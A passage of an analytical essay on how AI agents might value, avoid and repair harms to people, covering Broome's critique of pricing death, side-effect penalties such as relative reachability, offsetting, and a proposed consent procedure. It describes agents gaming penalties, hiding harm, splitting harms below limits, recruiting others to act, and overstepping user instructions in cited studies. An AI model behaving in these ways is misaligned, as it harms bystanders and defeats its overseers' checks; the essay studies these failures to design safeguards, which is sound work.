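Broome excluded bequests for simplicity. If bequests are allowed, a father might agree to die for a sum that would rescue his children from poverty, and the formula would then classify his death as compensable. This is a good reason not to base the list on the formula alone. Willingness to pay is even less suitable. As Marginal Revolution's *Why they might drum me out of the Economists’ Corp* (2006) notes, a selfish person would pay everything she owns to stay alive. An agent that valued Lena's life this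 way would price it at 40,000 dollars.

If a death has an infinite cost, the test can never approve a project that is certain to kill someone and saves nobody. The economist E. J. Mishan tried to avoid this by pricing the risk of death. Suppose a tunnel exposes each of 10,000 residents to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and each would accept 20 dollars to bear it. The total cost is then 200,000 dollars, and the tunnel passes the test if its benefits are worth more, although on average one resident will die.

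Broome thought this used people's ignorance against them. In one of his cases, a computer has put the names of the people who will die in a sealed box. The project passes the test only because the box stays shut. If anyone opened it, the people named would refuse any offer of compensation, and the project would fail. In another case, one project will kill a single known person and a second will kill a thousand people whom nobody can yet identify. Under Mishan's method, the second project ranks higher. Broome also supposed that people might ignore a risk of 1 in 10 million and ask for nothing. In a country of 50 million, a project could then kill five people at random without their deaths counting as a cost.

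His main argument is that a project passes the compensation test on the grounds that nobody ends up worse off, and this can't be true if the project kills someone. The government doesn't know who will die, but it knows that someone will and that no payment could compensate that person.

Broome argued that the compensation test can neither justify a project that kills someone nor show that it is wrong. He compared money to roses. If compensation were paid in roses, many worthwhile projects would seem to have an infinite cost, because no number of roses makes up for a major loss. That would show only that roses are a poor measure. Likewise, a project isn't shown to be wrong just because no amount of money makes up for a death it causes.

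### The value of a statistical life

Economists call the 200,000 dollars in the tunnel example the value of a statistical life. It is the total that many people would accept for small risks that add up to one expected death, not a sum for which anyone has agreed to die. Jones-Lee (1979) disputed Broome's conclusion in a reply that shares his paper's main title, *Trying to value a life*. James Buchanan and Roger Faith replied the same year that the only test of whether a project is better for everyone is whether everyone affected agrees to it. Mishan had already argued that economists should accept each person's own judgement of her interests, even if she knows little about the risk.

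Lena's case shows what these judgements can and can't measure. Assume that her utility is zero if she dies, whatever she has been paid. She will accept a probability p of death for a payment m if (1 − p)·u(w + m) is at least u(w). With her utility function and 40,000 dollars, the smallest such payment is

$$m = \frac{40{,}000\,p}{0.2 - p}$$

| Risk of death | Smallest payment | Payment divided by risk |
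|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,105 | 210,500 |
| 1 in 10 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 19 in 100 | 760,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 1 in 5 or more | None | None |

The amounts are invented, but Broome (2022) explains the pattern in *How to value a person's life*. As the risk grows, Lena becomes less likely to live to spend the money, so each dollar does less to persuade her. The badness of the risk rises only in proportion to its probability. If payments measured that badness, every figure in the last column would be the same.

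Adding up payments therefore makes the same average number of deaths look cheaper when more people share the risk. Exposing 10,000 people like Lena to a 1 in 10,000 risk costs about 200,000 dollars, while exposing ten of them to a 1 in 10 risk costs 400,000, even though one person dies on average in both cases. Broome accepts that spreading a risk may be fairer, but he points out that the payments favour spreading it for a reason unrelated to fairness.

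Broome's preference for judging a project by its actual results also has a weakness, because the agent has to decide before anyone can know those results. If Lena alone faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, she will almost certainly survive, but nobody can know in advance whether she will lose nothing or her life. His argument becomes much stronger as the number of people grows. With 10,000 independent risks of this size, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person dies, and with 100,000 the chance is above 99.99 percent.

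The value of a statistical life is still useful for deciding how much to spend on safety. If people would need 200,000 dollars to accept risks that add up to one death, a barrier that prevents one expected death for 150,000 dollars is worth buying. But an agent can't claim that the 20-dollar payments leave nobody worse off, just as paying a dollar to everyone under the flight paths wouldn't have made up for Jeb's lost arm.

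### When waiting is worth more than acting

Irreversibility matters even for losses that money could cover, because someone who can't undo an act can't use what she learns later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out this argument in 1974 for decisions about developing wild land.

In a two-year example, Ines owns a computer disk full of old field recordings. If she wipes it, she can rent out the space for $3,000 a year. In a year, an expert will tell her whether the recordings are worth $10,000 or nothing, and both are equally likely.

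| What Ines does | Expected value over two years |
|---|---|
| Wipes the disk now | 3,000 + 3,000 = 6,000 |
| Keeps the recordings whatever the expert says | ½ · 10,000 = 5,000 |
| Waits for the expert, then decides | ½ · 10,000 + ½ · 3,000 = 6,500 |

If she had to choose now between wiping the disk and keeping the recordings for good, she would wipe it. Waiting is better than either, because she can keep the recordings if they turn out to be valuable and rent out the space if they don't. The option value is the extra 1,500 dollars she gets by waiting instead of keeping the recordings for good. This value depends on the deletion being permanent. If she could restore the recordings at no cost, she would do best to wipe the disk immediately and expect 9,500 dollars.

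Suppose an agent wipes the disk without asking her. She loses 500 dollars, because she would have waited. A valuer who ignored option value would assume that she would have kept the recordings regardless, compare 5,000 dollars with the 6,000 she can now earn in rent, and conclude that she had gained 1,000 dollars.

But option value doesn't justify avoiding every irreversible act. If the recordings had less than about a 43 percent chance of being valuable, Ines would do better to wipe the disk at once. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If an agent spends a week studying a leaking gas pipe before acting, an explosion may destroy the building.

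### Detecting what an agent can no longer undo

An agent can't take special care with irreversible acts unless it notices them. One simple approach is to penalize the agent whenever it can no longer return to its baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* points out that this penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so the agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. A cooking robot that has to break eggs for an omelette would then have no reason to avoid breaking the crockery. Krakovna (2018) calls this a "what the hell effect" in *AI Safety*.

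Relative reachability is meant to fix this by looking at every state the agent could have reached:

$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s';s) - R(s_t;s),\ 0\big)$$

S is the set of possible states, s′ is the baseline state and s_t is the current state. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach s from x and 0 if it can't, so d is the share of states that are reachable from the baseline but not from the current state.

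A room with three vases, each intact or broken, has eight possible states if everything else is ignored. All eight are reachable while the vases are intact. Once one vase is broken, four remain reachable and d is 0.5. With two broken, d is 0.75, and with three it is 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but each broken vase adds only half as much as the one before. In a larger room, breaking the eleventh vase would add about 0.0005, and the agent would again have little reason to be careful.

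The researchers tested their measure, relative reachability, in a small simulated world where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it will be stuck forever, or take a longer route and push it somewhere it can be moved again. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route. With the simpler penalty it didn't, because moving the box at all incurred the maximum penalty.

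Neither measure shows which losses matter to people, because relative reachability gives every state the same weight. If the agent's model describes Lena as either alive or dead, her death makes half the states unreachable, just as breaking a vase does. The agent would also receive no penalty for frightening a child for an hour if every later state remained reachable. Krakovna accepts that people may care about effects that don't reduce future options. The formula could give some states more weight than others, but someone would have to choose those weights.

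The result also depends on how the designer describes the world. If a state includes only a blue vase on the shelf, the agent can return to that state by buying another blue vase. If the state also specifies that Lena's grandfather made the vase, no purchase can restore it. The second description captures what Goodin means by an irreplaceable thing, but the agent would need to know the vase's history.

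Krakovna adds that a realistic environment has far too many states to check, and suggests using a representative sample. A sample could still help an agent recognize that it may be about to do something permanent, so that the agent could stop and ask someone who knows what the loss would mean.

### Bans, thresholds, approval and consent

An agent that may not count payment against an uncompensable harm still needs a rule for when it may risk causing one. That rule must account for the risk of death that almost every act carries. If an agent sends out delivery vans, for example, each trip might have a 1 in 50 million chance of killing a pedestrian.

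An absolute ban on risking death would stop the vans and ambulances. It would also stop projects like the one Broome imagines, which would save millions of people from great suffering but is bound to kill someone. A ban on all irreversible acts would be stricter still, since the cooking robot couldn't break an egg. A narrower ban is easier to defend. It would forbid an agent to cause an uncompensable harm on purpose, or to do something it expects will kill a particular person. It would allow the vans, but it would also allow acts that foreseeably kill a thousand unidentified people.

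A probability threshold allows small risks and forbids large ones. If the limit is 1 in a million, every trip passes. But the limit has to apply to the operator's total risk, or Broome's country could go on killing five people at a time. With a yearly limit of 0.01 expected deaths, the operator's vans could make 500,000 trips a year. The agent would refuse the next trip, although it is no more dangerous than the first, which would give the operator a reason to make its vans safer. Someone independent would need to estimate the risks. A single limit also doesn't account for what each trip is for, so it might stop an ambulance on a dangerous road while allowing a slightly safer trip to deliver shoes.

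A human reviewer can take benefits into account, and could let the ambulance go while holding back the shoes. Recourse, the bonding system for software agents, leaves actions such as irreversible transfers to strict approval rules for similar reasons. But reviewers can't examine everything. At two minutes each, 20,000 requests a day would take about 667 hours. The operator would have to hire more than 80 reviewers or let reviewers approve requests without reading them.

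In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight may become overloaded before humans can intervene. They sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organization may control all the agents, several may agree on rules for a shared environment, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The organization that deploys an agent has less control over what happens in each successive case.

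A reviewer would have to see an irreversible payment before it leaves, because checking the records afterwards would be too late. If a firm's agent sends money to another of the firm's own agents by mistake, a manager can order it back, but there may be nobody to give that order to if the money goes to an unknown agent on the open internet. It makes sense to save reviewers' time for irreversible acts and for serious risks to identifiable people.

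A designer could also adopt a ban that only the affected person can lift. This works well in medicine, where a patient may accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in an operation that will probably let her walk again, but it would also stop the vans.

Consent in return for money also needs more scrutiny as the risk rises. With the utility function above, Lena would refuse any sum for a 25 percent chance of death. If a real person accepts 500 dollars for that risk, she may misunderstand it, be desperate, or be thinking of her family, so an agent shouldn't count the payment as compensation. People may still take large risks. A mother, for example, can consent to give her son part of her liver without anyone claiming that a payment makes up for her possible death.

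Even under these rules, the vans cannot meet a strict no-worse-off criterion, because each trip very slightly increases the risk to some pedestrians without compensating them. A designer who wants deliveries therefore has to tolerate some uncompensated risk and should publish the limit on that risk. If a van kills someone, the operator should pay the victim's family for what the family has lost, but the agent should still record the death as a harm that no payment covered.

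## Keeping a reason to repair harm already done

An agent that gets no credit for payments or other repairs has nothing to gain by making them. Suppose the agent that manages building works cuts the bakery's power by accident. If nothing can reduce its penalty, hiring a generator for the bakery only adds to its costs, so it doesn't hire one. If a repair cancels the whole penalty, the agent has a reason to hire the generator, but much less reason not to cut the power on purpose, because the generator would be its only cost.

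Researchers who study side effects have met the same difficulty with offsetting, which is sometimes what a designer wants and sometimes defeats the purpose of the task.

### The vase and the door

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the standard example of the bad kind of compensation. A vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The agent also incurs a penalty whenever the world differs from how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The vase would have broken in that case, so an intact vase counts as a deviation.

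Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step the deviation lasts, and it rescues the vase with 15 steps left. It finishes with 35 points if it leaves the vase safe, but with 48 if it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks two steps after the rescue. In the paper's tests, several penalties of this type led the agent to put the vase back. An agent with no penalty almost always left it safe, so the penalty caused the damage. Krakovna's early explanation, quoted in *Worrying about the Vase*, is that these measures penalize saving a vase as heavily as breaking one.

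Undoing an effect after collecting the reward is called ex post offsetting. In ex ante offsetting, the agent arranges the undoing beforehand, for instance by building a device that rescues the vase and then puts it back. An operator that places money in escrow before its agent cuts the power does something similar. Banning every arrangement of this kind would therefore also ban the advance funding that protects victims.

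*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of desirable offsetting. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so it should offset its earlier action by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that offsetting is undesirable when it undoes something the task was meant to achieve, such as the rescue of a vase, and desirable when it undoes a by-product, such as the open door.

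### What a stepwise baseline removes

A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, rather than with never having acted. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent can't lower its penalty by putting the vase back. In the conveyor belt tests, agents left the vase intact under every penalty that used this baseline. To catch delayed damage, the agent also predicts what would happen if it took the action and then stopped, and compares that with what would happen if it skipped the action.

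Unfortunately, the same change removes the agent's reason to close the door. Suppose the agent loses 10 points if the vase breaks and 1 point for the time spent closing the door.

| | Compared with never acting | Compared step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves the door open | −10 | −10 |
| Agent closes the door | −1 | −11 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the 10-point penalty when it opens the door, because it predicts that the vase will break if it then does nothing. Closing the door doesn't remove the penalty. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent incurs no further penalty for letting it break.

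Krakovna describes a worse case in a forum post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). A self-driving car accelerates along a straight road toward a red light and a pedestrian, and will keep rolling unless it brakes. The car incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and after that the collision is the default. Braking does not reduce that penalty and may count as a new deviation. An agent that has incurred the full penalty for a harm at the start has no reason to limit the harm afterwards, even when that would be easy.

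### Attempts to separate good offsetting from bad

Krakovna and colleagues recommend returning to a baseline in which the agent never acted, and relying on the task reward to protect what the task achieved. Instead of a single reward for rescuing the vase from the belt, the agent would earn a point for every step in which the vase is intact, so putting it back would lose the agent future points. For tasks that can't be rewarded this way, Krakovna suggests restarting the comparison whenever the agent earns a task reward, so that the rescued vase becomes part of the new baseline. This works only if rewards are rare and mark finished work.

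In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) raise three objections to rewarding every state in which the task is complete. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects in those states. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished also has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that "offsetting is still an unsolved problem".

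Lindner and his colleagues suggest drawing a causal graph of the task. The agent may not interfere with anything that the completed task causes, but it may undo the other effects of its actions. The vase survives because the agent rescued it, so the agent must leave it alone. The open door isn't a result of reaching the shop, so the agent may close it. They leave open how to extend this to tasks where the agent earns reward bit by bit.

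Nobody appears to have produced the new baseline they called for. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) proposes the step-by-step penalty that gave the robot its points back when it left Ben a meal, so repair counts in full. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, partly because it never penalizes the same action twice. When Marklund and colleagues described the side-effects literature in 2026, their examples dated from 2017 to 2020, which is weak evidence that researchers moved on without settling the matter.

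Even a test that perfectly separated the vase case from the door case wouldn't settle the bakery's case. Cutting the power is a means to finishing the building works, just as opening the door is a means to reaching the shop, so by that test restoring the power is desirable offsetting and should count. But the agent could have planned the cut and the repair together from the start, which the no-worse-off criterion was supposed to prevent. The designer wants the repair to count once the harm has happened, without the prospect of repair making the harm worth causing.

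### A debt and a fixed charge

One way to get both is to split the penalty in two. The agent incurs a debt equal to the neutral valuation of the loss, which repair can reduce, and a fixed charge for acting without consent, which it can't. This is a proposal that nobody appears to have published or tested. Let D be the valuation, R the part of the loss that a repair makes good and F the fixed charge. Then

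$$\text{penalty} = F + \max(0,\ D - R)$$

In this example, the debt is the bakery's loss of 12,000 dollars and the charge is 6,000. This time the operator would gain only 5,000 from the cut, and hiring a generator at once for 4,000 would spare the bakery its whole loss. The table shows the operator's gain minus the penalty and the cost of any repair.

| What the agent does | Repair never counts (penalty 12,000) | Repair counts in full | Debt of 12,000 and charge of 6,000 |
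|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the power on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts it and doesn't repair | −7,000 | −7,000 | −13,000 |
| Cuts it and hires a generator | −11,000 | +1,000 | −5,000 |

If repair never counts, the agent leaves the power on, but it won't hire a generator after an accident. If repair counts in full, its best plan is to cut the power and hire one. With the split penalty, its best plan is to leave the power on, but if it has already cut the power, it gains 8,000 by hiring the generator. The fixed charge doesn't affect the decision to hire, because the agent incurs it either way.

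The charge works like a stepwise penalty, since the agent incurs it once and can't earn it back. The debt is measured against the bakery's position before the harm, however many steps have passed, so the agent always has a reason to close the door behind it. Because the debt counts only losses to people, rescuing a vase creates no debt, and the agent has no reason to break it afterwards.

If the agent can only pay money, paying $12,000 clears a debt of $12,000, so the agent is indifferent between paying and not paying. The designer can make paying the better option by letting the debt grow. At 1 percent of the original sum per day, waiting 30 days would add $3,600. The growing debt also gives the agent a reason to act before the bakery becomes desperate.

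The agent shouldn't estimate R itself, because it would gain by exaggerating what its repair achieved. It also isn't obvious what a good repair looks like. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons of plans for recovering from harm that a computer agent had caused. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even if they were less thorough. When the researchers used these judgements to choose among an agent's plans, the results beat the unaided agent's by 120 Elo points, which means winning about two comparisons in three.

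But two people rating the same pair of plans agreed only a little more than chance would predict, and the raters hadn't suffered the harm. A quick fix may look sensible to someone comparing two descriptions and still leave the bakery without half its orders. The valuer should therefore assess how much of the bakery's loss remains rather than how much observers like the repair.

A repair can also do new harm. Naiff and Goel accept that an agent should often undo short-lived effects, but warn against reversing old changes that people have come to rely on. If the agent wrongly moved a shared folder a year ago, moving it back may disrupt the work of everyone who has since adapted. Except in an emergency, the agent should ask before making a repair. The bakery, for example, should be free to refuse a noisy generator and take money instead.

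### Gains larger than the charge

The split penalty discourages the cut in the table only because the operator gains so little. Let G be the gain and k the cost of the cheapest full repair, which here is less than the debt. The agent still does better by causing the harm whenever

$$G > F + k$$

In the bakery's original case, the operator gained 50,000 dollars. The agent would cut the power, incur the 6,000 charge, spend 4,000 on a generator and come out 40,000 ahead. To make restraint at least as good, the designer would have to raise the charge to 46,000. Some other job will bring in more than that, and the designer can't know every future gain.

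So a designer who wants to prevent deliberate harm probably also needs a hard constraint. It would forbid any plan in which the agent expects someone to bear a loss they haven't agreed to, whatever the gain and whatever repair follows. The exceptions would be cases where an independent person has found that consent wasn't feasible and the agent may rely on a neutral valuation.

The constraint has to apply to losses that people would actually bear before any repair. An agent that opens a door and then closes it causes no loss in between, so its plan passes. The temporary pipe that keeps Dev's water running also passes, because it prevents the loss instead of making up for it. A plan to leave the bakery without power for a week and pay on Friday fails. Some cases will be borderline, such as a generator that arrives an hour late. A designer might let the constraint ignore very small losses,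 as long as they still count towards the debt.

With the constraint in place, the penalty mainly governs harms the agent didn't foresee, and what it does after any harm.

### Accidents

It is hard to decide whether the fixed charge should apply to accidents. If it doesn't, an agent can save 6,000 dollars by making a deliberate cut look accidental. If it does, an agent that took every reasonable precaution incurs the same charge as one that took none, and may refuse useful work to avoid it.

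A reasonable compromise is to base the charge on what the agent predicted before it acted, according to records it can't edit. As with Mira's weak ceiling, the prediction should include whatever the agent could have learned with reasonable effort.

The debt gives the agent some reason to be careful even without the charge. If each dig has a 1 percent chance of cutting the bakery's line and a generator would cost $4,000, the agent expects to lose $40 per dig and will spend up to that much to avoid the risk. If no generator is available, the expected loss rises to $120.

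An agent needs a reason to limit harm even when the harm can't be compensated. If a van hits a pedestrian and the penalty is already at its maximum, the agent has no reason to call an ambulance. The penalty for a death should therefore be finite and higher than the penalty for any injury, so that the agent still gains by saving the person's life. This is consistent with refusing credit for payment, because an ambulance reduces the harm itself, while money sent to the family after a death doesn't.

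All of this assumes that the penalty, unlike a bond the agent doesn't know about, affects what the agent does. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a way to build incentives into the software that runs a personal assistant and measures whether they change the assistant's behaviour. A designer could test the penalty the same way, by raising it in a simulation and seeing whether the agent's choices change.

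### The temptation to conceal harm

An agent can also avoid both parts of the penalty by hiding what it did. Suppose it can report the power cut and hire the generator, which costs it F + k, or say nothing. If someone later discovers the cut, it will be too late for a generator, and the agent will incur the charge and the full debt. With q as the chance of discovery, concealment pays if

$$q\,(F + D) < F + k$$

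With the bakery's figures, the agent does better by hiding the cut if the chance of discovery is below 56 percent. Raising the charge to 46,000 would have prevented the deliberate cut, but it also raises that threshold to 86 percent. A heavy charge may therefore prevent some planned harms but leave more accidental ones unreported. This is another reason to prevent planned harm with a constraint and keep the charge moderate.

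The designer could waive the charge for accidents that the agent reports promptly. Reporting would then cost only the 4,000 for the generator, and the agent would gain from concealment only if the chance of discovery was below 22 percent. If one hidden accident in ten is discovered, the agent would still hide accidents unless concealment carried a further penalty of more than 22,000. The waiver can't extend to deliberate harm, because the agent could then cut the power, report and repair the harm, and incur no charge.

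A careless measure of repair can reward an agent for hiding harm. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a small simulation in which an agent works on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The agent can carry dirt to a bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so covering the dirt scores as well as removing it and takes far less effort. A valuer who judges a repair by the agent's own report, or by whether the bakery's lights are on, relies on a similar measure.

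An agent might even deceive itself. Naiff and Goel note that if an agent's penalty depends on its own model of the world, it has an incentive to change that model until its impact looks small. Li and colleagues avoid the question of concealment by assuming that a separate classifier has already detected the harm. For a real agent, somebody has to detect the harm, using evidence from the people affected as well as from the agent's logs.

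Honest records also help with the repair itself. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested agents that took over unfinished work containing an error. When the record kept the error and added a truthful note with the correct value, agents recovered 66 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent when the note was neutral. When the record instead presented the correct value as something the agent had already done, recovery fell from 50 to 44 percent. A receipt reporting success for a step that had never taken effect lowered task success by 17 points.

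The paper leaves open whether the note has to be true or only has to suggest that work remains, and a test with a false note is planned. Either way, an agent that marks the bakery's power as restored while the ovens are still cold makes the next agent less likely to restore it. The debt should therefore stay in the record, next to a description of the harm, until the valuer confirms that the bakery has recovered its loss.

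## Combining the rules in one decision procedure

The rules on consent, valuation, escrow and uncompensable harm can give different results depending on the order an agent applies them in. If it gets a valuation first, it has little reason to ask for consent. If it starts by buying consent, it may pay for permission to do something that no payment should cover. The six steps below are a proposal, and nobody appears to have published them as a set or tested them.

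1. List everyone the act could leave worse off, what each might lose and how likely that is. Fix each person's baseline from records that predate the plan.
2. Stop if the act would push the operator's total risk of uncompensable harm over its published limit, or would expose an identifiable person to a serious risk of such harm. Only a human reviewer may reopen the plan.
3. Have an independent service ask everyone on the list to agree to the act and the payment.
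4. If anyone refuses, do not act.
5. If the service can't reach someone in time, act only if the harm to that person is bounded and money can make up for it. A neutral valuer must already have estimated the loss, and the operator must already have secured enough money to cover it.
6. Afterwards, repair the damage and pay whatever the valuer finds is still owing. Do not treat the victim's acceptance as proof that the payment is enough.

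A delivery van's tiny risk of killing a pedestrian can pass step 2, but the agent must report that risk as uncompensated.

### Why refusal must not lead to a valuation

The check for uncompensable harm comes before any offer of money because one person's consent can't cover another person's death. A reviewer may also find it harder to stop a plan once the operator has paid everyone on a street to accept it. A patient can still agree to a dangerous operation, but a doctor, rather than an agent offering payment, should discuss it with her.

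Step 4 is the strictest, and a designer may be tempted to soften it by sending refusals to the valuer. Suppose the valuer thinks a week without power would cost the bakery 9,000 dollars, though its owner wouldn't agree for less than 12,000. The agent offers 9,001. She accepts, because if she refuses she will lose her power anyway and get 9,000. Let p be the price she signs for, r her reservation price and v̂ the valuation. Her signature then shows that

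$$p \ge r \ \text{ if refusal keeps the power on}, \qquad p \ge \hat v \ \text{ if refusal leads to a valuation}$$

The second expression does not depend on her own price, just as the settlement after the harm did not, so step 3 would become a formality.

A refusal is also evidence that the valuation is too low. Say bakeries' losses from such a cut are spread evenly between 4,000 and 20,000 dollars, and the valuer, who can't see their accounts, values each loss at the average of 12,000. If the agent offers everyone 12,000, the owners who would lose more than that refuse. Their losses average 16,000, so paying them the valuation would leave them 4,000 short on average. Owners who happen to be away are a more typical mix, so 12,000 is about right for them on average, though it would still underpay some.

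This gives an owner on holiday less protection than one at home, which seems unfair. She can avoid that by registering a standing refusal before she leaves, or by naming someone to answer for her. If the service delivers the notice and she ignores it, her silence still counts as a refusal.

### Four versions of the bakery case

In each version, an agent that manages building works wants to cut the bakery's power for a week. As before, the operator would gain 50,000 dollars and the bakery would lose 12,000, but this time nobody can hire a generator large enough for the ovens. The firm could keep the ovens running by laying a temporary cable around the site for 20,000 dollars.

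In the simplest version, the owner agrees, but the agent's list also includes two assistants who work by the hour and would each lose 600 dollars. The owner can't agree for them, so the service offers her 15,000 dollars and each of them 700. All three accept, and the payments count as compensation because each of them could have kept the power on by refusing. If the work then needs an eighth day, the agent has to ask again, since nobody agreed to that.

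If the owner refuses, the line stays up. The agent can't take the same plan to a valuer, but it can lay the temporary cable, which still leaves the operator 30,000 dollars ahead. The changed plan has to start again at step 1 because the cable might block somebody's gate. If no cable were possible, the refusal would cost the operator 50,000 dollars, and the two sides would lose a joint gain of 38,000 dollars.

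In the third version, the owner is trekking for three weeks and nobody can answer for her. An independent person first asks whether the job can wait. If waiting would cost only some crane hire, it should. Suppose instead that water is getting into an old junction box and may short-circuit it within days. The valuer estimates the bakery's loss at 12,000 dollars and thinks it could be as high as 16,000, so the operator puts 16,000 in escrow. If the owner returns and shows that she lost 14,000, the escrow covers it. If she might have a hospital contract that the valuer can't see, the valuer may be unable to set an upper limit. The harm then isn't bounded, and the agent may not cut the power under step 5.

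In the last version, the line also powers a home ventilator that keeps the bakery's neighbour, Tomas, alive. Its battery lasts eight hours. The plan stops at step 2, however much the operator could pay, and the agent shouldn't offer Tomas money to take the risk. A human reviewer might consider the temporary cable together with a backup supply. If each has a 1 in 200 chance of failing that week and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 40,000. But if one careless electrician installs both, the chance could be close to 1 in 200, so the reviewer has to find out what could make both fail. Tomas must also agree to the new plan, and no payment offsets the remaining risk.

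This assumes the agent knows about Tomas, whose ventilator doesn't appear on the bakery's electricity bill. Finding everyone affected is probably the hardest part of the procedure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies. The order can affect the vendor, a rival, the manufacturer and even the safety of workers, though none of them took part in the decision to let the agent act. The building agent should ask the electricity company who else uses the line and whether anyone depends on it for medical equipment. If it can't find out, it can't bound the harm and must leave the power on.

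### Six ways to evade the steps

An agent can get a lower price at step 3 by weakening the owner before it asks, and it may do this unintentionally. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant that helps one person in a grid world with a bystander. The help reduced the bystander's power to act in between 27 and 96 percent of the generated worlds, and the frequency depended strongly on the assistant's objective and capability. An auditor who looks only for a deliberate scheme would miss such cases. The rule that the owner's baseline must predate any harm from the operator's agents should therefore apply whatever those agents intended.

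An agent can get around steps 2 and 5 by splitting a harm into pieces that each fall below a limit. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that could enforce a limit on the running total. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the agreed limits, and a separate program blocks the action if the proof fails. In the paper's example, an agent that arranges a family's trip may commit at most 2,000 euros in total, including fees, however it divides the sum.

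A limit on harm could work the same way. But the system covers one agent under one contract, so ten agents that are each allowed to cause 500 dollars of harm to the same person could together cause 5,000. Keeping one total per affected person, shared by all the operator's agents, would fix this.

Step 5 fails if the agent makes the owner unreachable, which it can do just by waiting until she goes trekking. An absent owner costs the operator 12,000 dollars, compared with 15,000 if she agrees and 20,000 for the cable if she refuses. The independent person should check when the agent first planned the work and treat a needlessly late request as a refusal. The designer could also make the operator pay an absent owner at least what her refusal would have cost, which is 20,000 dollars in this case. That works less well when no alternative plan exists, because a refusal would then cost the operator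 its whole gain, and charging that much would stop nearly every job that affects an absent person.

Step 5 also fails if the operator chooses the valuer. In Ciliberto and his colleagues' example, both parties agree in advance on a language model and a prompt for rating hotels. If the agent dislikes a rating of 5 and asks again, it gets the recorded 5, so it can't keep asking until the answer suits it. But an absent bakery owner can't help choose the valuer, so the operator would choose alone. The recorded rating also applies only to the same hotel and the same evidence, so an agent might get a new rating by adding a photograph. Someone other than the operator should assign the valuer, and the first estimate should stand unless someone other than the agent reports new facts.

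An agent can also get somebody else to do the harm. The building agent might ask the electricity company's agent to schedule maintenance that week, and the ovens would go cold without the building agent cutting the power itself. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes an agent that can't take a forbidden action itself but emails a person and persuades them to take it. An agent could also build a second agent without its own restrictions and leave the harm to that one. Step 1 fails in these cases if the agent lists only the effects of its own acts, so the list should also include the effects of whatever it asks, pays or builds others to do.

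Even that repair may not work between companies. Reid and colleagues warn that agents from different organizations can together cause failures that no single organization's controls cover. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that liability won't help either if nobody can trace the harm to whoever started it. Each request between agents should therefore carry a record of who made it and on whose behalf.

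The last evasion is to redefine the baseline in step 1. Setting the baseline in a contract beforehand prevents most of this, but the contract may contain a bad default. Lindner and colleagues note that when an agent takes over a moving car from a person, even a baseline in which it never acts is unsafe. An agent that takes over a building's electricity supply could likewise claim that the supply would have failed without it, and therefore that a week's power cut does the bakery no harm. When an agent takes over something that is already running, the baseline should be the service people had before.

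### Whether agents ask before they act

The procedure works only if the agent stops before it acts, which agents often failed to do in the tests reported in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper used 286 simulated tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped their instructions, such as by deleting emails when the user had asked only for suggestions. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents overstepped 19.2 percent of the time.

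The agent overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs where it consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 percent of the others. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for the model, its reasoning effort, the software that ran it and the type of task. More reasoning effort made almost no difference. The lower rate doesn't show that asking prevents overstepping, because a more careful agent might both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also answered every question and refused anything outside the instructions, which is far more than a busy person can be expected to do.

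*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had ten models judge proposed actions in 48 scenarios, then carry out the same tasks with simulated tools. All ten were less likely to stop and ask when acting than when judging. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a designer shouldn't trust an agent's answers about what it would do.

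When Pochampally made an action irreversible, the models' willingness to go ahead fell by between 17 and 63 percentage points. Whether other people would see the result had almost no effect. That is a little worrying for bystanders, though a result can be visible to others without harming them.

The most encouraging result was that three of the models chose correctly at least 97 percent of the time when a written policy settled whether to act or ask. This is a good reason to write the steps down, but the models were given the relevant facts in those tests, whereas in step 1 the agent has to find them.

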